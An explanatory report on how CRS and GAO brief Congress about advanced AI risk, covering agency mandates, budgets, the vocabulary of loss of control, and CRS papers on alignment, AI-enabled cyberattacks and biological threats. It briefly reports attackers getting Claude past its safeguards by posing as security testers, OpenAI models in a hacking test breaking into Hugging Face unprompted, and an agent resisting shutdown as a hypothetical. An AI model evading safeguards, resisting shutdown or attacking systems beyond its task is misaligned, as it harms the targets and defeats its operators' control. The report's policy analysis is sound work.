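# How the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office describe advanced AI risk to Congress

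## What are CRS and GAO, and what do they write for Congress?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are two agencies that inform the United States Congress. Both are in the legislative branch and do not report to the President. Together they write about almost everything the federal government is involved in, including artificial intelligence (AI). CRS explains issues without taking sides. GAO audits federal agencies, assesses technologies and recommends fixes for the problems it finds. Congress has other sources of help, such as the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, but legislators turn to CRS or GAO for an in-house account of what an advanced AI system might do and what the law could do about it.

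### Two mandates

CRS began in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service, a small unit of the Library of Congress. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 renamed it CRS, greatly expanded its research role and required it to assist committees and members "without partisan bias". It is still part of the Library, and the Librarian of Congress appoints its director. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Research Service* lists five research divisions and about 200 administrative and support staff.

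CRS policy goes further than the statute by barring its analysts from making any recommendations, even ones that both parties might welcome. An analyst may write that Congress could require AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, set out what supporters and critics expect from such a rule, and point to the legal obstacles, but may not write that Congress should pass it. Many CRS titles therefore include the phrase "considerations for Congress," which usually refers to a set of policy options, meaning courses of action that the paper describes without endorsing any of them.

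Congress created GAO through the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 to investigate how the government receives and spends public money. The 1970 act authorized it to evaluate the results of federal programs as well. GAO cites both laws in its 2017 *Congressional Protocols*, which sets out how it deals with members. Its auditors follow published standards that require them to let an agency comment on a draft report about itself.

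GAO also makes recommendations, which are actions it formally urges a federal agency to take and then tracks until it closes the matter. *Artificial Intelligence* (Ariga, 2024) described to a House committee a December 2023 report on how the major federal agencies were using AI, in which GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. GAO's recommendations are not binding, but agencies often comply. As of August 2025, agencies had carried out about 84 percent of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), the Senate testimony of GAO's acting head.

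GAO can also urge Congress itself to act. For example, it urged lawmakers to let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury so that the government would stop paying dead people. Congress allowed the sharing for three years and later made it permanent. A CRS analyst could have described that reform and its possible savings, but could not have urged anyone to adopt it.

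GAO's power to make recommendations about advanced AI is limited. Its authority is tied to federal money and federal law, so when it receives a request, it considers, among other things, whether the body or program receives federal funds or operates under a federal statute. GAO can examine how the Department of Defense buys AI, but it has no general power to audit a private company that trains a model with its investors' money. In its technology assessments, which study what a technology does and what effects it has, GAO offers policy options rather than recommendations, much as CRS does. GAO therefore usually offers options on how the country should regulate AI companies, and makes firm recommendations mainly on how federal agencies manage their own affairs.

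### Size and money

GAO is much larger than CRS. For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress gave CRS $136.1 million and GAO $811.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). GAO's budget for that year supported the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff. The entire Library of Congress, which includes CRS, has about 3,100, as Newlen (2026) told senators in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*.

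GAO is also shrinking. Its direct appropriation has stayed flat since fiscal 2024 while pay and prices rose, and even the increase that Brown requested for fiscal 2027 would leave it with about a tenth fewer staff than at the end of 2024. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee instead approved a bill that would cut GAO's funding by about a quarter, to $611.9 million, while giving CRS slightly more than before. House appropriators had tried and failed to cut GAO's funding by nearly half the year before. Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026) reported that the agency heads who defended their budgets in the Senate in April 2026 avoided the subject. The 2026 House bill would also bar GAO from suing the executive branch over withheld funds unless Congress first votes to allow the suit, which suggests that the dispute is about GAO's oversight of those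 funds rather than its work on AI. But a smaller GAO would still have fewer people to work on AI.

The Comptroller General heads GAO for a single fifteen-year term. Orice Williams Brown has been Acting Comptroller General since 30 December 2025. According to AICPA's *Orice Williams Brown*, she will serve until the President nominates a permanent Comptroller General from a list that Congress proposes and the Senate confirms the nominee.

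### From request to report

GAO chooses little of its own work. Congressional requests and mandates (orders that Congress writes into statutes, resolutions or committee reports) take up 95 percent or more of its resources, and mandates account for about half of the work in progress. GAO gives mandates first priority, followed by requests from party and committee leaders, then requests from individual members. A committee's chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) have equal standing, which helps considerably to keep GAO useful to both parties. The Comptroller General reserves a small share of resources for emerging issues that nobody has asked about.

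A ranking member in the Senate who wants to know whether a department keeps track of the AI tools on its networks can write to the Comptroller General. GAO accepts or declines the request, generally within ten business days, and an accepted job waits until a team is free. The team then meets the senator's aides to settle the questions and spends about three months designing the audit, according to GAO's *Reports & Testimonies*, an outline of the process on its website. After the fieldwork, the auditors hold an exit conference with the department's officials to check the facts, and then send the department a draft. The department has up to 30 days to respond. GAO prints the substance of the response with its own assessment, and typically issues the report about two weeks after the comments arrive. The senator may delay the report's public release for up to 30 days, but a mandated report is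 released immediately.

A request to CRS is less formal. A staffer calls or fills in a form, and an analyst replies by phone, in person, or with a memo written for that office alone. CRS keeps both the question and the answer confidential, but GAO will say who requested ongoing work if asked, unless the work is classified or an investigation.

CRS analysts write some of the papers that circulate to all of Congress because they expect a subject to come up, and others because offices keep asking about it. Brooklyn Law School's *CRS reports* quotes CRS's description of its reports as "both anticipatory and on-demand research and analysis". Each draft goes through internal review, but CRS does not print replies from the agencies or companies it discusses. Readers of a GAO audit can see where the department disagreed, while readers of a CRS report have only the analyst's account of who holds which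 view and must rely on the analyst to present those views fairly.

### Who advises Congress on technology

In 1972 Congress created a third source of advice on such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, where scientists and engineers wrote long studies of new technologies under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The office closed after a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995 to save money. Its subject was left to CRS and GAO, which did not get its staff. GAO began trying out its own technology assessments on a small scale in 2002. In January 2019, after appropriators had urged it to give science a more prominent place, it formed a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. Ariga testified that the team had grown from 49 people to 156 by September 2023. GAO also draws on outside experts through a standing contract with the National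 Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which it has had for more than a decade. AI was only one of the subjects those 156 people covered, since their work spanned every science, from fusion energy to vaccines.

### The vocabulary of advanced AI

GAO uses "artificial intelligence" for computer systems that solve problems and perform tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines generative AI, a part of that field, as models trained on large volumes of data that can generate new content such as text, images, video, computer code or music. A chatbot that drafts a floor speech is generative AI, while software that matches a face to a passport photograph is AI but not generative.

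A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it appeared in March 2023, but it no longer is because newer models have surpassed it. This makes the term awkward to write into a statute, since a law that defined the frontier by the abilities of one year's best model would soon cover many ordinary ones.

An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human supervision. For example, a chatbot can suggest why a program crashes, but an agent can also open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again until they pass, all while the person who set the task is away.

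*Catastrophic risk* means the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, the failure of critical infrastructure or, at the extreme, human extinction. For example, a model could give a small group the help it needs to make and release a deadly virus. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent could copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its operators have tried to shut it down.

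Catastrophic risk and loss of control should be treated as separate problems, though people often confuse them. In the virus example, the model does exactly what its user wants, and the result is a catastrophe. An agent that ignores an order to stop and wipes a test database is out of control, but the damage can be repaired in an afternoon. The remedies also differ, since limits on who may use a model or what it will answer address the virus but do little about an agent that its own developer cannot stop.

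### What a staffer can read

CRS papers come in several lengths. A CRS Report (R) covers a subject in depth, such as Laurie Harris's comparison of American and foreign approaches to regulating AI. An In Focus (IF) is two pages long, and one of them covers AI agents and cyberattacks. An Insight (IN) is a short note on a current event, such as the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. A Legal Sidebar (LSB) briefly discusses a point of law, such as how antitrust law bears on collaboration over AI safety. CRS's list of its products that focus on AI, updated on 20 November 2026, has 75 entries, counting each podcast and its video as one entry: 27 In Focus papers, 19 Reports, 13 videos, 8 Legal Sidebars, 7 Insights and an infographic. The list sorts them under twelve headings, including elections, facial recognition, health care and patents. There is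 no heading for catastrophic risk or loss of control, so a staffer interested in those subjects has to look under defense, biological sciences or the general overview.

CRS analysts also testify at hearings, including on subjects other than AI. *Examining Local Needs in Disaster Recovery* (Jaroscak, 2026), for example, is testimony to a House subcommittee on housing and insurance. CRS also writes summaries of bills, and has tried using AI to do so. Newlen reported that CRS tested six large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and judged fewer than three percent of 3,000 machine-written summaries acceptable. Without the models' names or the date of the trial, this result is weak evidence of what current systems can do, but it does show the standard that CRS applies to a neutral summary.

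GAO's main product is the audit report, which examines a federal program and may end in recommendations. Its technology assessments examine a technology and its consequences. Brown's testimony lists 44 assessments since 2019, including those still under way. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title, and three of those deal with generative AI. GAO also publishes Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page summaries similar to CRS's In Focus, and issued one on generative AI in June 2023. In fiscal 2025, GAO's experts testified 46 times and gave what GAO calls technical assistance, which can be a briefing, a white paper or comments on a bill, more than 640 times.

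GAO puts all its unclassified reports on its website for free. For decades, CRS gave its reports only to Congress, and outsiders relied on copies that members released or private collectors gathered. The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2018, which became law on 23 March of that year, required publication, and a public website opened that September. The site also keeps old versions, according to a library catalog's entry for an In Focus by Keating-Bitonti (2024), *United States Fish and Wildlife Service*. Because CRS revises many papers under the same number, readers can use these versions to see how a paper on AI changed from one year to the next.

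The 2018 law does not cover the memoranda CRS writes for a single office, and no law makes its private briefings public. Both remain confidential unless the office that requested them decides to release them. An analyst answering one senator's question about loss of control may go into far more detail than a two-page paper for all 535 members of Congress allows, or may say much the same thing. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they can judge what CRS has told Congress about AI only by its published papers.

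## What do CRS's general reports say about advanced AI and catastrophic risk?

CRS has written very little about catastrophic risk in its general papers on AI. Three papers introduce AI as a whole, all by Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy. The shortest, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is a two-page In Focus published in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT was released. Harris kept revising it, and the fifth version is *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Harris's twelve-page overview of the field, *Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 118th Congress*, was published in August 2023. The longest paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is 27 pages and compares American and foreign approaches to regulation.

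The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Chris Jaikaran and colleagues, is a short explainer on an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. It is relevant here because of how it describes AI safety.

### What a word search finds

A search for five terms gives a rough idea of how thoroughly these papers cover the subject. "Catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" are the usual words for the most serious risks. A search for "frontier" would find any discussion of frontier models, and one for "general intelligence" would find any mention of artificial general intelligence, an AI system that could match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI and several of its rivals say they aim to build such a system. The counts include titles, quotations and footnotes but not web addresses.

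| Paper | catastrophic | existential | extinction | frontier | general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Focus on generative AI, June 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview, August 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In Focus on generative AI, April 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report on regulation, June 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Executive order explainer, July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

"Existential" appears once, in a passage that Harris quotes from a Stanford University report. "Frontier" appears twice in the Congressional Research Service report on regulation, both times in footnotes, once in the name of a California bill and once in the title of a research paper. So none of the five terms appears in Harris's own sentences in the three general papers. "Frontier" becomes common only in the 2026 explainer, which is about an order that applies to "covered frontier models".

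These counts measure vocabulary and can miss relevant passages, so the papers also need to be read. A sentence about AI helping someone design a biological weapon concerns a catastrophic risk but may use none of the five terms. Harris also refers to frontier models in other ways, such as by calling them "the most cutting-edge LLMs" (large language models) or by citing the amount of computing power that a developer used to train them.

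### The 2023 overview

On the third page of the Congressional Research Service overview, Harris describes the general risks of AI in about 160 words, after covering its benefits at similar length. Harris starts with bias, then says it is hard for anyone to assess what a system is doing because many systems cannot explain their decisions and depend on huge datasets that few outside researchers can obtain. Harris then mentions false output, returns to bias, and ends by questioning whether existing law is adequate and noting possible job losses and a shortage of people with the right skills.

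Harris states the problems of bias, opacity and false output as facts, writing, for example, that large models "are routinely biased", but attributes the worries about law and jobs to unnamed "stakeholders". For the doubts about the law, Harris cites a 2021 Brookings Institution article by Anton Korinek with "AI control" in its title. The sentence it supports refers only to "societal and ethical issues", so the worry about controlling AI is visible only in the footnote.

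The overview then covers the spread of AI in health care, education and national security. In health care, Harris warns that a flawed system in wide use could injure many patients, which is the closest the overview comes to describing large-scale harm in its own words. The education pages cover cheating, biased algorithms and students' privacy. The national security pages are mostly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, including the Department of Defense's at least 685 active AI projects and its budget request of about $1.1 billion for fiscal 2023.

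The gravest warning in the Congressional Research Service overview is a quotation from Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organization. It is the last sentence of the national security section, and it warns that AI systems "pose grave security challenges" for which the United States is unprepared, including new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. Matheny wrote this in testimony to a Senate committee in March 2023, but Harris names him only in the footnote. The paper's summary leaves the warning out. It notes that AI can be biased, opaque and expensive to develop, but does not mention weapons of any kind.

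Harris's overview also cites a mixed account of the pace of AI progress from the 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field. The AI Index reported that yearly improvement on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, "continues to be marginal", but also that AI was starting to speed up scientific research. Harris did not discuss what systems much more capable than those of 2023 might do, or how soon they might exist. The overview's closing questions for Congress include how to minimize "current harms and potential future negative outcomes", but it gives no examples of the future outcomes.

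The overview mentions neither of the two open letters that had made AI risk front-page news a few months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling on developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

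The Congressional Research Service overview includes the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House on 21 July, two weeks before the overview came out, so timing does not explain why it omits the open letter that leading executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in May. Harris also reported the opinions of the Chamber of Commerce, which wanted regulation, and of analysts who suspected that technology firms wanted it for their own benefit, so CRS was not declining to report opinions. An open letter is good evidence that prominent people believe a danger is real, even if it is poor evidence of the danger itself, and CRS papers routinely record who believes what.

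### Hidden capabilities and emergent abilities

One idea in the 2023 papers, "capability overhang", bore directly on the dangers of advanced AI. Harris wrote in the overview that generative models had shown this overhang, meaning that they have abilities that "researchers have not uncovered or thought to test for yet". The CRS In Focus of June 2023 defined the term slightly differently, as "hidden capabilities that their developers and users did not anticipate", which emerge as models grow larger.

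That second definition conflates two ideas. A hidden capability is one that a model already has but nobody has found. For example, a user might discover two months after a chatbot's release that a certain style of question gets it to write working attack software. An emergent ability is one that a larger model has and smaller models of the same kind lack, such as doing arithmetic.

By April 2025, Harris had dropped the word "hidden", and that month's Congressional Research Service text refers to "emergent abilities" instead. The rest of the definition is unchanged. The new term fits the definition better, since the sentence was always partly about growth in size and links to a magazine article about the unpredictable abilities of large models.

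But the two ideas have different implications for legislation. If abilities emerge unpredictably with size, a developer cannot be sure in advance what its next model will be able to do, which is a reason to test the model once it exists. If abilities can stay hidden, tests may miss some of them, and a model that passes may still be dangerous. The revision kept only the first idea, so it no longer gives a reason to doubt test results. Both versions discuss these abilities in the background section, next to an explanation of how the models work, and neither describes them as a risk.

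The list of concerns also changed. In 2023 it began with false output and the spread of misinformation, followed by bias, ethical questions about AI in schools and research, and the effect on jobs. The 2025 version still starts with false output and bias, but adds that researchers had found legal mistakes by language models to be "pervasive" and that a judge had thrown out an expert's testimony because it contained fake information from an AI tool.

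Harris also added a paragraph on safety and security. It describes jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a system into ignoring its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker disguises malicious instructions as harmless input to make the system do something such as leaking data. It also raises the concern that companies may store Americans' data abroad, as analysts had warned about the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paragraph is an improvement on 2023 because it tells Congress that people can get around a model's safeguards. However, it doesn't discuss what they might then do with the model, so it doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to swear from one that gets it to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious.

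Both versions ask whether Congress should restrict generative AI in "high-risk scenarios", and both give mental health therapy and forensic sketches as examples. A bad chatbot therapist or a misleading police sketch could ruin someone's life, but these harms affect one person at a time. Two pages leave room for only a few examples, and the ones Harris chose would lead a reader to think of high risk as a risk to individual patients and suspects.

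The Congressional Research Service's 2025 revision did not tone down the whole report. In 2023, the agency asked whether to support or require independent testing. In 2025, it first asked a sharper question, whether companies' assessments of their own models are adequate. The revision also covers "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, and notes that they still make frequent mistakes. It does not cover AI agents, although most accounts of loss of control are about them.

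### Alignment and "existential" risk in the 2025 report

Harris went further in the Congressional Research Service's June 2025 report on regulation, though only for about half a page. Harris first describes familiar risks: lost jobs, harm to civil liberties from biased or improper use, and loss of privacy through technologies such as facial recognition. Supporters of new regulation, Harris writes, believe that rules are necessary because AI systems "might function dangerously or unpredictably". Harris uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of a safe system as one that should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Opponents reply that existing laws can handle such risks and that new rules could slow American companies while China catches up.

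Harris says that Congress could approach AI by emphasizing safety, security, innovation or some mixture of them. "Regardless", Harris adds, the technical challenges of aligning AI with human goals and values "remain", and researchers are still working on reliable methods that scale. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Harris doesn't attribute the claim to anyone else, so CRS itself was telling Congress that the problem was unsolved. "Regardless" means that the problem remains whichever approach Congress prefers, even if a legislator cares only about beating China.

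The sentence does not explain why an unsolved alignment problem matters. Alignment failures range from a customer service bot that flatters people instead of helping them to an agent that resists its operators' attempts to shut it down, and a reader new to the subject could easily think only of the bot. Harris also cites an article on the World Economic Forum's website, which is an odd source for a technical claim when alignment researchers have published a large literature.

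The Stanford quotation, which follows immediately, comes from a September 2024 report by Florence G'sell for the university's Cyber Policy Center. Harris introduces it as a summary of "the authors' views". According to the quotation, AI regulation is urgently needed, but its effects are hard to predict and bad regulation could backfire. Governments still cannot wait for perfect information, it argues, because by then it may be too late to prevent "existential or unacceptable risk". Harris does not say what an existential risk from AI would be or how likely anyone thinks it is. Harris's next paragraph is about supporting innovation and protecting privacy and civil rights.

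"Unacceptable risk" may also confuse readers when it reappears in the European part of the Congressional Research Service report. There it is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. These are abuses of AI by governments and companies, and they have little to do with humanity's survival. A reader who remembered the phrase from the Stanford quotation could conclude that European law had already prohibited the dangers mentioned in that quotation.

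The rest of the report mentions catastrophic risk only briefly. The only concrete examples of mass harm are in a text box on state laws, where Harris describes a California bill that would have required developers of certain large models to test them before release. The bill, which the governor vetoed, covered harms such as the creation of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harris explains in the European section that EU law presumes a general-purpose model to pose "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Harris does not define systemic risks.

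Near the end, Harris mentions a possible "race to the bottom" in which haste makes AI systems unsafe, "as some experts have warned". The footnote cites an Axios article about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories. A legislator might well have given the warning more weight if the main text had named him. The 2023 overview treats Matheny's warning the same way.

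In the two longer papers, Harris tends to state everyday harms such as bias, false output and lost privacy directly, and to attribute the gravest ones to others. Harris cites supporters of regulation for the view that AI might behave dangerously, a RAND witness on biological weapons, and a Stanford report for the word "existential". This is partly sensible, because anyone can document a biased output, while the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened is a matter of judgment. The exception is alignment, which CRS itself described as unsolved, without explaining the consequences.

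### From safety to security

The 2025 report also describes a change in how governments talk about AI. Harris writes in the summary that the Biden administration's focus on AI safety "appears to be shifting toward security concerns" under the second Trump administration. The report cites two pieces of evidence from early 2025. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February and dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets voluntary standards for AI, reportedly removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills listed in its agreements with scientific partners.

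Harris did not define AI safety and AI security against each other in 2025. Jaikaran and colleagues came closer in July 2026, in the Congressional Research Service explainer on Executive Order 14409. The order asks companies to let the government examine certain advanced models before release, focusing on what they can do in cyberattacks and cyber defense. Jaikaran and colleagues write that the order continues an apparent shift from AI safety ("e.g., encoding alignment with human values") to AI security ("e.g., protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks").

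The "e.g." marks both phrases as only examples. But the explainer doesn't otherwise describe AI safety, so a reader new to the field will probably mistake the example for a definition, and it covers only a small part of the subject.

Most of what developers do to keep people from misusing a model falls outside alignment with human values. A developer can train a model to refuse to help make a biological weapon, which one could reasonably call alignment. But refusals can fail, as Harris explained a year earlier in a paragraph on jailbreaks. Developers therefore also test what a model could do for a determined attacker, watch for suspicious use and limit access to the most dangerous functions. These measures don't encode values, and they would be necessary even if the training usually worked.

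The example also leaves out control, which operators need most when alignment has failed. Elsewhere in the CRS explainer, Jaikaran and colleagues quote a presidential memorandum that requires AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These properties are a fair summary of what many safety researchers are trying to achieve, but the authors do not connect them with safety.

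"Encoding" is also misleading because it suggests that programmers write human values into a model as they might write a tax rate into accounting software. As Harris explains in the In Focus, a language model's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts, and none of them contains a human value that someone could read or correct. Developers reward the behavior they want and then test whether they got it. Much of the difficulty is in knowing whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody tested.

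A member of Congress might also read "human values" as a political phrase. One of Harris's sources for the changes at NIST is a Wired article about instructions to remove "ideological bias" from AI models. Someone who has followed that argument could think a policy of encoding values is about which opinions a chatbot should express, while safety researchers are often asking whether its operators can rely on it or shut it down.

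The security example is narrow in a different way, because it mentions only attacks on AI. The order deals at least as much with attacks that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service explainer, agencies must assess how advanced models could be used in offensive cyber operations, and a model's cyber capabilities determine whether the order covers it. An agent that broke into another company's computers while carrying out a harmless task would fit neither example well. Nobody would have attacked the AI, and the failure might come from poor supervision or an insecure test environment as much as from the agent's values.

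CRS's account of the two executive orders makes the change look smaller than the words "safety" and "security" suggest. President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, required developers of certain powerful models to report to the government on their training and testing. Jaikaran and colleagues note that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. But the review in the new order is voluntary, and the order deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. A staffer could probably explain these differences to a member better without using the words "safety" and "security."

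### The list of AI papers

The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 list of AI products has 75 entries. The general heading, technology and regulation, has 13, followed by defense and national security with 12 and infrastructure with 10. Generative AI and economics have seven each, and finance, health care and the biological sciences have five each. Facial recognition has four, patents have three, and elections and the right of publicity (control over the commercial use of one's name or likeness) have two each.

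CRS's coverage of infrastructure has grown the most. Its February 2025 list had 42 entries, of which only a paper on semiconductors had a title about the hardware behind AI, and no title mentioned data centers. In the November 2026 list, eight titles mentioned data centers, including papers on their electricity, their water and Congress's power to regulate them. The comparison is approximate because CRS reorganized the list in between, and the ten infrastructure entries include videos and a directory of experts. Still, members have reason to ask about data centers, which raise electricity bills and use land in particular districts.

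No title on the 2026 list includes "risk", "catastrophic", "existential", "frontier", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". Two titles include "safety", one on antitrust law and the other on AI in the biological sciences. The introduction to the list describes the worries about AI as misinformation, changes in employment, and "social, ethical, and security risks". That sentence differs from the February 2025 version only by an added "in", although the list had grown by more than three quarters.

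A paper's title is a poor guide to its contents. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: U.S. and International Approaches and Considerations for Congress* told Congress that the alignment problem was unsolved, which its title does not suggest. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is mostly about cybersecurity, although it sounds like a paper about keeping powerful systems under human control. The CRS list also leaves out papers that discuss AI only briefly, and it cannot include confidential memoranda. The list is therefore good evidence that CRS has not published a paper devoted to catastrophic risk from AI in general, but weak evidence about how often its analysts discuss the subject.

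The 2023 overview is no longer on the list, and CRS appears to have published only one version of it. The written general introduction now on the list is Harris's 2025 report. In the overview, Harris referred readers to CRS papers on AI and national security and on emerging military technologies. The footnotes of the 2025 report cite CRS papers on financial services, elections, health care and the 2024 British election, but none on weapons or biology, although CRS had published on both. To find those, a reader would have to follow another footnote to the full list of AI products and search there.

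## How has CRS described AI-aided cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons?

CRS's papers on cyberattacks, biology and weapons are written by specialists and cover severe harm from AI in more detail than its general papers. Catherine Theohary, who covers cyber and information operations, wrote the one on cyberattacks with Kelley Sayler, a specialist in advanced technology and global security. Sayler also writes the papers on autonomous weapons. Todd Kuiken, who writes the ones on biology, used to be a senior research scholar at a center for genetic engineering and society, according to NC State University's *GES Center Lectures* (2025). The specialists' papers tend to make narrower claims than the general ones, so readers can compare many of those claims with other evidence.

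### AI agents and cyberattacks

Theohary and Sayler published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, a Congressional Research Service In Focus, on 14 January 2026 and revised it on 3 February. The minor revision corrected the name of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, noted that the law had expired, and slightly broadened a closing question about it.

Theohary and Sayler first define "agentic" as autonomous, or independent, then quote an IBM definition that requires only limited supervision. These definitions differ because supervision is a matter of degree. An agent that asks a person to approve every command and one that runs alone for a week both have limited supervision, but only the second is independent. A law that covered only "autonomous" systems could miss the supervised agent, which might do just as much damage if its supervisor approves everything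 without reading it.

CRS also reports that there was no known official government guidance specifically on agentic AI. It cites *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), by CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information center. CRS calls this a study, but CSIAC wrote it in reply to a single inquiry, limits such replies to four hours of research, and warns that this one is not a comprehensive analysis. So short a search is weak evidence that no guidance existed. The statement is also now wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* describes a report in which the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its counterparts abroad warned that hackers can easily misuse AI agents, and suggested layered defenses.

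The main risk described in the Congressional Research Service paper is that AI agents can do work that normally takes a team of skilled hackers, such as studying a target, writing the code to break in and sorting through stolen data. Theohary and Sayler conclude that state-backed groups and less sophisticated criminal groups "could potentially" carry out large attacks. They devote one sentence to attacks that disrupt essential services and give no example.

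Theohary and Sayler cite two incidents, both of which Anthropic discovered and reported. In August 2025 the company described "vibe hacking", in which people directed the operations and used AI to help. In September it detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The attackers allegedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate 80 to 90 percent of a campaign against about 30 organizations. They got around its safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm running an authorized test. People reportedly still chose the targets and approved the removal of data. Theohary and Sayler call the September campaign the first documented case of a cyberattack orchestrated by AI, but they add that some researchers doubt it was as successful or as autonomous as reported.

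The doubt matters because the figure comes from the company whose model the attackers used, and CRS doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. If an agent sends thousands of probes and a person makes five decisions, the agent has performed nearly all the actions, but the attack may still depend on the person. A legislator therefore can't tell from the figure alone how much skill the attackers needed.

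Both versions also say that GTG-1002 "targeted the code behind" Claude's tools, which sounds as if the hackers were after Anthropic's own software, but the next sentence describes them using Claude to attack others. The phrase may be a garbled reference to Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells.

Theohary and Sayler write that defensive agents could spot unusual activity, respond immediately and anticipate future threats. Their best evidence is a contest run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in which AI systems found and fixed real software flaws, in some cases faster than human teams. They don't say whether attackers or defenders stand to gain more. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation, concludes that attackers are likely to benefit more in the near term. According to the National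 Academies' announcement of the findings, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, attackers will need less time, expertise and effort.

The paper closes with questions for Congress about the Pentagon's readiness, the testing of commercial models and the expired law. It also describes a committee that Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up to study AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including the path to artificial general intelligence. Theohary and Sayler define artificial general intelligence in one sentence because the term appears in a defense statute.

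### What later evidence adds on cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found that the models' ability to carry out cyber tasks without human help is growing fast, and faster in 2026 than the earlier trend suggested. This supports CRS's claim that agents can take over skilled work. But tests on set tasks don't measure how often criminals use a model or how well it works against a defended network.

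Criminals seem to have been slower to adopt AI than the tests alone suggest. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that several barriers to adoption were only starting to fall, including high costs, restricted access to models and criminals' lack of reasons to change tactics. That fits CRS's cautious wording, "could potentially." There is now much more evidence of misuse than the two incidents in the CRS paper. Anthropic has published an analysis of misuse of its generally available models that includes 13,873 observations of malicious activity, although an observation isn't necessarily a complete attack.

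The paper soon became dated. In April 2026, two months after the revision, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research organization CSIS. Legis1, a legislative news service, says CRS updated the paper in July. Its summary mentions no attack later than the 2025 espionage campaign.

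Also in July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability began acting on their own and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*. Nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target, whereas people chose the victims in both incidents that Theohary and Sayler describe. Theohary and Sayler could hardly have predicted in January that this would happen, but their questions for Congress are about adversaries who exploit AI and don't cover an agent that attacks a company without any adversary telling it to.

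### Biological threats and help for non-experts

AI could make a biological attack easier in two ways. It could design a new harmful molecule or DNA sequence, which would mostly help someone who already has a laboratory and the training to use it. It could also help an untrained person make something that scientists already know how to make.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken 2023) discussed both. Its main evidence on design was an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which changed its AI model for finding drugs to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the company's criteria, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The company didn't try to make any of them. The experiment also concerned chemical weapons, so it is only indirect evidence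 about viruses and bacteria, which would have to function as living things.

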